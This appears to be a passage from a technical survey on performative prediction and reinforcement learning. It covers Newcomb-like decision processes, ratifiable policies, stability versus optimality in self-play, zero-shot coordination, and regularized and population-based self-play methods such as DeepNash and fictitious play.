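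Rank and colleagues' new algorithm keeps each policy for several rounds, then retrains on data from all of those rounds, not just the last. This helps most when the environment changes slowly, because the earlier data are still informative. If 90% of a difference between environments can persist from one round to the next and each policy stays for five rounds, then under one permitted setting the algorithm needs about 28% as many samples per round as it would using the last round alone. In their simulations, it also converged faster than the other retraining methods.

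### When a larger state is enough

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when the population has a memory, the institution faces an ordinary decision process. The state is the current distribution, an action is a choice of model to deploy, and the transition map gives the next state. They add that specialized algorithms are still more efficient than general reinforcement learning, again because the institution sees samples as well as rewards.

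In the larger process, changing the model over time can work better than keeping any one model fixed. In the earlier pricing example, demand was 100 − 2θ at price θ, and the best price, 25, earned 1,250. Suppose customers react partly to last month's price, θ′, so that demand is 100 − 0.5θ − 1.5θ′, with a minimum of zero. Every fixed price earns as much as before, but a seller who alternates between 0 and 100 earns 5,000 every second month, an average of 2,500 a month. Brown and colleagues define the optimum as the fixed model with the lowest long-run loss, which excludes such strategies.

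A larger state is enough for an agent that chooses individual actions only if the policy has no further effect on what happens next once the state and action are known. In a loan example from Basu and colleagues, the population's average credit score moves partly towards a value that depends on the bank's grant rate, defined as the average probability of approval. With thousands of applicants, this rate is almost the same as the share of applications the bank actually approves, so adding the average score to the state is enough. With three applicants, the two can differ widely, and the average score then responds to approvals the bank was likely to make but did not.

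### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a response to the policy itself is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the policy. This is the same kind of object as the family of induced environments M(π) that Mandal and colleagues later studied. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the policy takes one box. The transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average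 and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the policy's value is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Reward for one box | Reward for two boxes | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so always two-boxing is the only performatively stable policy. The value rises with p, so always one-boxing is performatively optimal. An agent that starts by always one-boxing and then retrains switches to two-boxing because it expects 15, but it then receives 5.

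The result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary decision process. With the original sums and 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing earns $11,000. A learner that compares the two actions learns from experience that one-boxing earns more.

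A predictor that relies on the agent's track record also gives an ordinary decision process. Let x be the probability that the opaque box holds 10. After each round, x becomes 0.9x, plus 0.1 if the agent took one box. Taking one box once gives up 5 now but raises x by 0.1 in the next round, 0.09 in the one after, and so on. With discount factor γ, the later gains add up to γ/(1 − 0.9γ). This is 6.6 at γ = 0.95, so the agent should take one box, and 4.7 at γ = 0.9, so it should take both. If the learner's state omits x and the learner considers only immediate rewards, it faces the problem in the table again, because x settles near p whichever action it takes next.

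Driverless cars can be in a similar position. Other drivers may have formed their expectations of a car from encounters with the rest of its fleet. For the manufacturer, those encounters are past actions, but they do not appear in that car's own history.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

The standard policy gradient averages q_π(a) ∇log π(a) over the actions the policy samples, where q_π(a) is the expected return after action a. In Newcomb's problem, the slope of log π(a) with respect to p is 1/p for one box and −1/(1 − p) for two, so the average is

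10p − (10p + 5) = −5.

The value 5 + 5p has a slope of +5. The standard gradient omits the effect of p on the contents of the opaque box, which adds 10 to the slope by raising the reward for both actions equally. This gradient compares actions taken under the same policy, so a change common to all of them cancels out. As a result, its sign is wrong here, and training with it drives p down to 0.

The standard gradient includes effects that pass through sampled actions, even delayed ones. In the track-record version, returns after one-boxing include the later increase in x. The standard gradient omits only the effects that a change in policy would have even if the agent took the same actions. The extra terms of the performative gradient account for these effects.

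Another remedy is to assign values to whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that does this on a Newcomb problem with boxes worth 10 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy c expects one-boxing with probability p(2c − 1) + 1 − c. The policy's value therefore has slope 20c − 11 in p, so one-boxing is optimal if c is above 0.55. The agent chose the optimal policy on both sides of this threshold. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An agent without that knowledge would have to try different values of p and measure the average reward for each, as in the derivative-free method of Chen and Huang.

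### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the return from each action and increasingly favour the actions with the highest estimates. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it uses only actions that have the highest expected return given that the policy is in use. The name comes from the view in decision theory that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best once it has been made. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational decision must meet this condition, which only two-boxing satisfies in Newcomb's problem.

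The main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that the learner eventually takes the highest-rated actions almost always. If the limit used an action that was worse than another, the learner's estimates would eventually reveal the difference and the learner would stop using that action, so the policy could not have been the limit. Tabular Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy and the learner keeps exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

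If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates of their value can stay wrong. The theorem then guarantees only weak ratifiability, meaning that the actions the policy uses are equally good. A policy that always one-boxes meets this condition because it uses a single action. A learner could therefore settle on that policy, but only if it never learns how much reward two-boxing gives.

Ratifiability and performative stability correspond closely. The returns in Bell and colleagues' definition are returns in M(π), a fixed environment once π is given, so standard results for ordinary decision processes apply:

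- If π is strongly ratifiable in every state, no other policy does better in M(π) from any starting state, so π is performatively stable.
- If π is performatively stable, it is strongly ratifiable in every state it can reach. Otherwise, it could gain by choosing a better action there.
- A policy that is strongly ratifiable only in the states it reaches need not be stable. The policy that never enters the treasure room, and would ignore the treasure if it did, is an example. Such policies are exactly those with a local gap of zero.

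When an environment has a single state, as in Newcomb's problem, strong ratifiability and stability are the same. When it has several states, a value-based learner that keeps visiting all of them can converge only to a stable policy. This correspondence applies to the original rewards. The penalized retraining of Mandal and colleagues can settle on a policy that mixes good actions with worse ones, and such a policy is not ratifiable for the original rewards.

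### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike process that responds continuously to the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, by Kakutani's theorem, but learners may fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city with probability ½ is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5 on average. A learner that almost always takes its highest-rated action can't settle on this policy, because at any moment it strongly prefers one city. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, it earns almost nothing, because Death predicts its current preference.

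Softmax learners, which choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with the actions' estimated values, can approach such mixtures. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The optimal and only ratifiable policy chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the learners reached it reliably if they became greedier slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and where experience near that mixture pushes a softmax learner away from it. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges in this problem.

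A learner can sometimes earn more by failing to converge. Bell and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses actions with the same probabilities as the learner, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In their simulations, learners kept switching between the three actions, and those that explored 1% of the time switched less and less often. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which earns −3 per round on average, the lowest value of any policy. Always playing rock earns 0, because every round is a draw. A learner that plays the action it currently rates highest 99% of the time draws nearly every round and earns about −0.09 per round, far more than the −3 it would earn by converging to the ratifiable policy.

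## Stability and optimality in self-play

In the rock-paper-scissors example of Bell and colleagues, the opponent always had the same action probabilities as the learner. Self-play creates such an opponent on purpose. In its simplest form, every player follows the latest version of the policy in training, so the opponents change whenever the policy does. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) calls this naive self-play.

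Let u(π, σ) be the expected payoff of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses σ. The game is symmetric if payoffs depend only on the policies and not on who uses them, so that the opponent receives u(σ, π). The induced environment M(π) is then the game against a copy of π, which has the same action probabilities but makes its own random draws. As long as the copy stays fixed, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, because a fixed opponent is just another part of the surroundings. A policy π′ earns u(π′, π) in this environment, so the two solution concepts become:

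- π is performatively stable if u(π, π) ≥ u(π′, π) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively optimal if u(π, π) ≥ u(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

A stable policy is a best response to itself, so two players who both use it are in a symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the definition of optimality, when a player switches to another policy π′, the opponent switches to it too.

We derived this translation from the definitions, but published work comes close to it. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, describe single-learner performative prediction as a game the learner plays against itself. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) considers a leader whose policy π₁ determines how a second agent plays, and treats that agent as part of the leader's environment M(π₁). The framework of Mandal and colleagues does not require the response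 to come from a rational agent with its own goals, so it can come from a copy of the learner.

### Three games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so u(π, σ) = −u(σ, π). Setting σ = π gives u(π, π) = −u(π, π), so u(π, π) = 0. Every policy is therefore performatively optimal. In rock-paper-scissors with the usual payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, always playing rock and playing all three actions equally often both average 0 against a copy. Only the second policy is stable, since paper beats constant rock.

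For a program that plays chess or Go, stability is the useful property because a stable π averages at least 0 against every opponent, including those it never met in training. π's average score against itself does not measure its strength.

A zero-sum game can have several stable policies, but a penalty can reduce them to one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) studies games in which each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty Ω(π) that depends on its own policy. Let A be the payoff matrix and V(π) = −Aπ + ∇Ω(π), and suppose π and π′ are both stable, with d = π − π′. Stability implies that d·(V(π) − V(π′)) is at most zero. The payoff term in this product, −d·Ad, is zero because A is antisymmetric (swapping the players reverses the sign of every payoff). If the penalty is strongly convex, its term is positive unless d is zero, so the two policies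 must be the same. Any positive curvature is enough, however large the payoffs, whereas the convergence theorem for retraining needed enough curvature to outweigh the feedback.

Now suppose both players receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Let a policy choose A with probability p. Against a copy of this policy, A earns 2p and B earns 1 − p on average. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both stable, and so is p = 1/3, where the two actions earn the same. The policy's value against its copy is 2p² + (1 − p)².

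| Probability of A | Value against a copy | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Yes |

Always choosing A is the only optimal policy. The stable policy with p = 1/3 is the worst policy, much like the only stable model in Miller and colleagues' example.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so always defecting is the only stable policy (and the only ratifiable one), and it earns 1 against a copy of itself. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 3p − p² against a copy of itself, which rises to 3 at p = 1, so always cooperating is performatively optimal.

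As in Newcomb's problem, the policy that does best once adopted uses an action that looks worse in the environment the policy creates. Oesterheld and colleagues connect the difference between stable and optimal forecasts to a dispute in decision theory. Stable forecasts correspond to causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, and optimal forecasts correspond to evidential decision theory, which also considers what the choice is evidence for. For example, a player who cooperates with a copy of itself has evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

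### Shared gains and transfers

The three games differ in how far the players' interests coincide. Any symmetric game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game:

s(π, σ) = ½[u(π, σ) + u(σ, π)]

a(π, σ) = ½[u(π, σ) − u(σ, π)]

The symmetric part s is what each player would get if they split their total payoff equally. The antisymmetric part a is what one player takes from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, s is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. A lone defector takes 2.5 from the cooperator.

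Let ∇₁ be the gradient with respect to a player's own policy and ∇₂ the gradient with respect to the opponent's, both calculated where the two policies are the same. Swapping the players leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of a. Hence ∇₂s = ∇₁s and ∇₂a = −∇₁a, and the learning and steering terms of the performative gradient are:

- learning: ∇₁u = ∇₁s + ∇₁a
- steering: ∇₂u = ∇₁s − ∇₁a

Their sum, the gradient of u(π, π), is 2∇₁s. Ordinary self-play follows only the learning term because it treats the opponent as fixed, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the copy. The table below gives the slopes for the three games, where p is the probability of choosing A or of cooperating.

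| Game | Slope of s | Slope of a | Ordinary self-play | Slope of u(π, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0 | ∇₁u | ∇₁u | 0 |
| Common payoff | 3p − 1 | 0 | 3p − 1 | 6p − 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.5 − p | −2.5 | −1 − p | 3 − 2p |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part favours cooperation, but the 2.5 that a defector can take outweighs it at every p. Ordinary self-play therefore moves towards defection from any starting point.

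*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves the closest published result. In symmetric games, differentiating one player's return through both copies of the policy is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards, and if the game is also zero-sum, this gradient is zero. This report derives the division of the gradient into a learning term and a steering term.

Their update also shows that steering is unusually easy to account for in self-play. It multiplies the first player's return by the gradient of the log-probabilities of both players' actions. The developer has the parameters of the response because the response is the policy itself, whereas a bank does not know how applicants would respond to a different model.

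A policy that is optimal against a copy of itself may do badly against other opponents. An agent trained with shared rewards in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates unconditionally, so a defector can score 5 in every round. To get agents that cooperate in the repeated game but are harder to exploit, Aghajohari and colleagues train the agent mainly against a "detective", a second network that learns to approximate the best response to whatever policy the agent has. The agent's gradient includes a term for the effect of its policy on the detective's action probabilities. This term has the same form as the transition term in the performative policy gradient.

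Self-play with shared rewards only supplements this training. It is meant to make the agent cooperate with itself, since an agent trained only against rational opponents may come to rely on their leniency. In the Coin Game, a grid game with a similar dilemma, an opponent that searched for its best response cooperated fully with the resulting agents but exploited agents trained by an earlier method. The optimal policy therefore depends on how the opponent changes with the policy. Unconditional cooperation is optimal with a copy, but cooperation has to be conditional when the opponent responds in its own interest.

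### Optimal policies in teams

When all players receive the same payoff, the antisymmetric part is zero, so ordinary self-play and the full gradient point in the same direction. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result for any number of players. If no small change to the shared policy raises the common payoff, then no single player can raise it by changing only their own strategy, even by a large amount.

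For the proof, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. Let all the players shift a small probability δ to that action. The chance that this changes exactly one player's action is proportional to δ, and the chance that it changes several players' actions is at most proportional to δ². If δ is small enough, the gain in the first case outweighs any loss in the second, so the shared policy is not a local optimum.

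In a common-payoff game, every performatively optimal policy is therefore stable. The converse is false. In the A-or-B game, B is stable but only a local optimum, and the mixed policy with p = 1/3 is stable even though it is a local minimum of the payoff.

The theorem also limits how much anyone can exploit an optimal policy in other symmetric games, by an argument derived here. If π is optimal for u, it is also optimal for s, because u(π, π) = s(π, π). The theorem then makes π stable in the game with payoff s, so s(π′, π) ≤ s(π, π) for every rival π′. The rival's gain against π in the original game is therefore

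u(π′, π) − u(π, π) = s(π′, π) − s(π, π) + a(π′, π) ≤ a(π′, π).

Against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 5 − 3 = 2, within the limit of 2.5. Emmons and colleagues prove a related result for teams whose members have slightly different payoffs. If the differences are at most ε, a local optimum is a Nash equilibrium to within kε, where the constant k depends on the game.

This result assumes that a policy can shift a little probability to a complete plan for the game. It can fail for neural-network policies, which usually choose actions separately in each situation. For example, suppose entering the treasure room carries a small penalty. If the policy that never enters is changed to have a slight chance of entering and a slight chance of taking the treasure once inside, its expected reward falls. The original policy is therefore a local optimum, even though a plan to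 enter and take the treasure could earn much more.

### Unfamiliar partners

Self-play can find a policy that is optimal for a team trained together but works poorly with new partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth. Any lever is a stable choice if both players always pick it, but only the first nine are optimal. Self-play settles on one of the nine arbitrarily, so two agents from separate training runs usually pick different levers and get nothing. If each picks one of the nine at random, their average reward is 0.11, compared with 0.9 if both pick the tenth.

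The same failure occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, varying the network and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent might hint at a colour to signal "discard your first card", and its partner would play its second card instead.

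Their remedy, other-play, trains an agent with a copy whose actions and observations have been randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged. In performative terms, it replaces the induced environment "a copy of π" with "a randomly relabelled copy of π". A policy that always picks the same one of the nine levers is then paired with a partner that picks each of them equally often, so its average reward is 0.11. Relabelling never changes the tenth lever, so always picking it gives a reward of 0.9 and becomes the optimum.

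For Hanabi, the relabellings were permutations of the card colours. The table gives average scores with and without other-play. Some agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable.

| Training | Paired with itself | Paired with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

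The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but their agents differ greatly as partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. However, other-play requires the developer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and it does not remove every arbitrary convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls other-play's proof of optimality informal and gives a more rigorous version of the problem.

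Other-play would not help in the A-or-B game because the game has no symmetries. Two agents with the optimal policy would coordinate on A, but if one training run ended at A and another at the stable policy B, agents from the two runs would earn 0 when paired.

In two-player zero-sum games, it makes no difference which stable policy a training run finds, at least against opponents who play equally well. If π and π′ are both stable, each averages at least 0 against the other. Their payoffs add up to zero, so both must average exactly 0.

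### Roles, shared policies and old opponents

In many games, the two players have different roles. In chess, for example, White moves first. A developer can restore the symmetry by having one policy play both sides and rearranging its view of the board, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Standard single-agent methods can then train the policy. Emmons and colleagues use a more general device that they call the veil of ignorance. If each player is equally likely to start in any role, choosing a complete plan for all the roles is a symmetric game, even if the roles are very different.

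Using one policy for everyone can also lower the best achievable payoff. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Two identical self-driving taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both must use the same policy, their best option is to pick a group at random, which earns 1.5 on average. This policy is performatively optimal and stable, and neither taxi can do better by changing alone, but sending one taxi to each group would earn 2.

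Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain borderline games, if a locally optimal shared policy randomizes, it stops being locally optimal once players may use different policies. In their tests on games with random payoffs, between 36% and 60% of the best shared policies randomized, depending on the size of the game. Small differences between players could therefore lead to better combinations of policies that self-play with a single policy cannot represent.

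In practice, self-play training most often violates the assumption that the opponent is the current policy. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the team of agents that became superhuman at the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against earlier versions. Its environment therefore depended on the history of its policies, as in performative prediction with a memory. The definitions of stability and optimality above still apply to the final policy, but they don't describe the environment in which it trained.

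### Several learners in one environment

In self-play, a single learner controls every copy, but separate learners can also shape the same data, as navigation apps do when they share the roads. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives each learner its own distribution map, which depends on all the learners' decisions, and distinguishes two equilibria. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner's decision is best if the data and the other learners' decisions stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also accounts for how its own decision changes the data.

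This use of the terms seems to conflict with the translation of self-play, where stability and Nash equilibrium are the same. In a pricing example that shows the difference, two sellers choose prices x and y. The first seller's demand is 100 − 2x + y, and the second seller's demand has the same form.

| What each seller anticipates | Price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: demand and the other price stay fixed | 100 | 0 |
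| Its own effect on demand | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Its own effect, with both prices moving together | 50 | 2,500 |

A price of 100, at which nobody buys, is stable for the same reason as in the one-seller example. It is a performatively stable equilibrium in the sense of Narang and colleagues, while the Nash equilibrium is 33.3. If a developer instead trains one pricing policy by self-play in a simulator that includes the demand formula, the induced environment consists only of the other seller's price, so 33.3 is the performatively stable price and 50 is the optimal one. The demand formula is part of the game's rules in self-play but part of the distribution map in the multiplayer theory.

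Narang and colleagues consider Nash equilibria more informative than stable equilibria, and more natural once learners begin to anticipate their effects on the data. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, prefer stable equilibria, which learners can check on current data. A similar disagreement exists over stability and optimality for a single learner. In the pricing example, though, both sellers earn nothing at the stable equilibrium.

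Zhong and colleagues also give a method for reaching stable equilibria without knowing the maps. They estimate sensitivity from how much each learner's gradient changes between rounds of retraining, then add enough curvature to the losses for retraining to converge. As with the penalties used for a single learner, the resulting equilibrium is stable for the adjusted losses but not necessarily for the original ones.

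The stable and optimal sets of models are the same in Piliouras and Yu's linear model with squared error, where several learners forecast the same outcome. The learners could be hedge funds whose trades move the price they are predicting. Piliouras and Yu call a set of models performatively optimal if it minimizes the learners' total loss. The forecasts shift the outcome but do not change how noisy it is, so no learner can gain by making the outcome less random, as the coin's forecaster did. The learners may not reach this solution, because their models can behave chaotically if their combined influence is too large for their learning rates.

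*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends performative reinforcement learning to several learners. Each learner's policy affects which states occur, the other learners respond with their own policies, and the joint policy also changes the rewards and transition probabilities. For instance, an AI assistant may change its users' preferences, and competing assistants may then exploit the change. The paper assumes that each induced game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever only that player changes policy. In a common-payoff game, the players' shared value is a potential.

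If the rewards and transition probabilities have limited sensitivity to the joint policy, a performatively stable equilibrium exists. It is also close to a Nash equilibrium. A player who changes policy, and whose change also alters the environment, can gain at most

δ = (ω_r + γω_p√S/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ)

per unit of distance between the old and new policies. Here ω_r and ω_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transition probabilities, and S is the number of states. With γ = 0.9, ten states and ω_r = 0.01, δ is 0.1 if the transition probabilities are fixed, but about 2.9 if ω_p is also 0.01. Since no value can exceed 10 when rewards are at most 1, the guarantee says little unless transitions respond very weakly.

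Mandal drops the limits on sensitivity by allowing mixtures of joint policies. If every player runs the weighted version of Hedge in each state, the mixture of their past joint policies approaches local stability in any such game, with or without a potential. Each player's bound depends on that player's number of actions rather than the far larger number of joint actions. His guarantee for global stability requires a potential, and the remaining gap grows with the potential's sensitivity to the joint policy.

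## Whether self-play training reaches a stable point

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the only stable policy plays all three actions equally often. A learner that starts with rock and always retrains against its latest copy never reaches that policy. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, so the learner cycles through the three actions forever.

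### Chasing the latest copy

Smaller steps alone do not stop the cycling. Suppose the copy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities ⅓ + d_R, ⅓ + d_P and ⅓ + d_S, where the three deviations add up to zero. The learner's average payoffs against it are

v_R = d_S − d_P, v_P = d_R − d_S, v_S = d_P − d_R.

The vector v is perpendicular to d and √3 times as long. A gradient step of size η adds ηv to d, which by Pythagoras' theorem multiplies the squared length of d by 1 + 3η². With η = 0.1, the learner circles the uniform policy, and its distance from that policy grows by about 1.5% at every step.

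An entropy bonus can change this by adding −τ Σ π(a) log π(a) to a player's payoff, where τ now stands for the weight of the bonus. The bonus is largest when the policy is uniform. The best response then plays each action with probability proportional to exp(v(a)/τ), which is approximately ⅓ + v(a)/(3τ) when the copy is close to uniform. Full retraining therefore rotates the deviation from uniform by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by √3/(3τ), or 1/(√3τ). The deviation shrinks only if τ is above 1/√3, about 0.58.

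Suppose the learner instead moves a fraction η of the way from its current policy to this regularized best response. It keeps 1 − η of the old deviation and adds a perpendicular one, so the squared length changes by the factor

(1 − η)² + η²/(3τ²).

This is below 1 whenever η is below 6τ²/(1 + 3τ²). For any positive τ, small enough steps therefore converge from nearby starting points.

| Weight of the bonus, τ | Change in deviation under full retraining | Steps that converge locally |
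|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.58 | any, up to full retraining |
| 0.5 | × 1.15 | below 86% of the way |
| 0.1 | × 5.8 | below 5.8% of the way |
| 0.01 | × 58 | below 0.06% of the way |

The multiplier for full retraining is the feedback ratio ρ. The copy moves as far as the learner, so ε = 1. The payoffs change by √3 per unit of movement, so β = √3, and the bonus has curvature m = 3τ at the uniform policy. This gives ρ = √3/(3τ), and retraining stops converging locally once ρ reaches 1. The bonus has its lowest curvature, 2τ, at a policy that splits evenly between two actions, so the convergence theorem guarantees convergence from every starting point only if τ is above √3/2, about 0.87.

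Small steps also helped with self-defeating traffic forecasts, where each change in the forecast moved the data in the opposite direction. In rock-paper-scissors, playing against a copy moves the learner's policy around the uniform policy. To first order in the step size, this brings it neither closer to uniform nor farther away, so with small steps even a weak bonus is enough to bring it back.

### Regularization in game-playing systems

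A large bonus does no harm in rock-paper-scissors because the uniform policy is already correct, but it distorts play in other games. Suppose there are two actions and A beats B, with payoffs of 1 and −1. A earns 1 more than B against any opponent, so a player should never choose B. The regularized equilibrium still plays B 24% of the time with τ = 0.87, and about once in 22,000 games with τ = 0.1.

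Magnetic mirror descent makes small bonuses usable. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, present it as both a way to compute equilibria and a reinforcement learning method. With a bonus for randomness, each update moves the logarithms of the action probabilities part of the way towards those of the regularized best response. If both players in a two-player zero-sum matrix game do this, their policies converge to the regularized equilibrium from any starting policies that give every action some probability. The step size η must be at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff, and each round then divides the guaranteed distance from the equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ. (The distance is a Bregman divergence, here a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.)

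For rock-paper-scissors with τ = 0.1, the largest step size the theorem allows is 0.1. At that step size, each update moves about 1% of the way, and the guaranteed bound on the distance falls to 1% of its initial value after about 463 rounds. Halving τ roughly quadruples the number of rounds. Without the bonus, the corresponding method, plain gradient steps, cycles or diverges at every step size.

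DeepNash is an agent for Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. It reaches an unregularized equilibrium by changing the policy it is regularized towards. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy. Once self-play settles under that penalty, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and training continues.

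Matching pennies illustrates the method. In this game, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and the penalty has weight 0.2. After the first round of training settles, the players choose heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time. Solving the same equations again with those policies as the reference gives 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%. The penalty never has to become small, because the reference moves to the equilibrium.

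In such matrix games, the method provably converges. At the scale of Stratego, DeepNash uses a neural network and reaches only approximate resting points. Because the network gives every action some probability, the agent occasionally made mistakes, so the researchers trained it to drop very unlikely actions. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and placed third on the Gravon games site. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin and needed orders of magnitude less computing and data than earlier efforts.

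### Playing against the past

Another way to stop the cycling is to train against a pool of earlier policies. The oldest such method, fictitious play, dates from 1951. In each round, the learner computes a best response to the average of all its past policies, so it retrains on the whole history.

If the learner starts with rock and breaks ties in favor of the action played less recently, it plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then keeps cycling through the actions in that order, playing each three times in a row. After 96 rounds it has played rock 31 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times. No opponent can gain more than about 0.01 per game against a policy that mixes the actions in these proportions. The learner's latest policy, however, is a single action, which loses every game to an opponent who knows it.

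The average is safe because of a general property of symmetric zero-sum matrix games. Suppose a mixture of policies is stable to within g when the opponent is always a copy of the policy drawn. For every rival π′,

E[u(π′, π)] ≤ E[u(π, π)] + g.

A policy scores zero on average against a copy of itself, so the right side is g. The payoff is linear in the opponent's action probabilities, so the left side equals u(π′, π̄), where π̄ is the average strategy. So u(π′, π̄) ≤ g for every rival π′. If g is zero, π̄ is a best response to itself, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

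A no-regret learner that plays against a copy of itself produces such a mixture, even if its current policy keeps cycling. But this argument depends on the game being zero-sum. In the earlier common-payoff game, where the payoff is 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, an equal mixture of "always A" and "always B" is stable and yields 1.5. The mixture's average strategy, which chooses A half the time, yields only 0.75 against a copy and is not stable.

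In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, a method that chooses opponents more selectively. It keeps a set of policies, measures how they score against one another, and solves the small game in which each player picks a policy from the set. It then trains a best response to that solution and adds it to the set. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set starts with only rock, the method adds paper. Paper is then the best choice in the set, so the method adds scissors. With all three in the set, the solution is to play each with equal probability. In a large game, training each best response takes a full reinforcement learning run.

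AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a league of agents with different training goals. The main agents had to perform well against the whole league. Other agents, called "exploiters", did not have to be hard to beat. They trained to find weaknesses, some in the main agents and others in the league as a whole.

### Latest copies compared with opponent pools

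Hernandez and colleagues compared several of these schemes on a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasts ten rounds, and the players remember the last three. The researchers saved 100 versions of each learner during training and played them against one another, with 30 games per pair.

| Opponents in training | How saved versions did against earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Latest copy only | Beat the version just before, but alternately won and lost against older ones |
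| Whole history | Beat most earlier versions |
| More recent half of the history | Beat most of that half, but lost to versions just outside it |
| Policy-space response oracles | Mostly improved, but versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26 |

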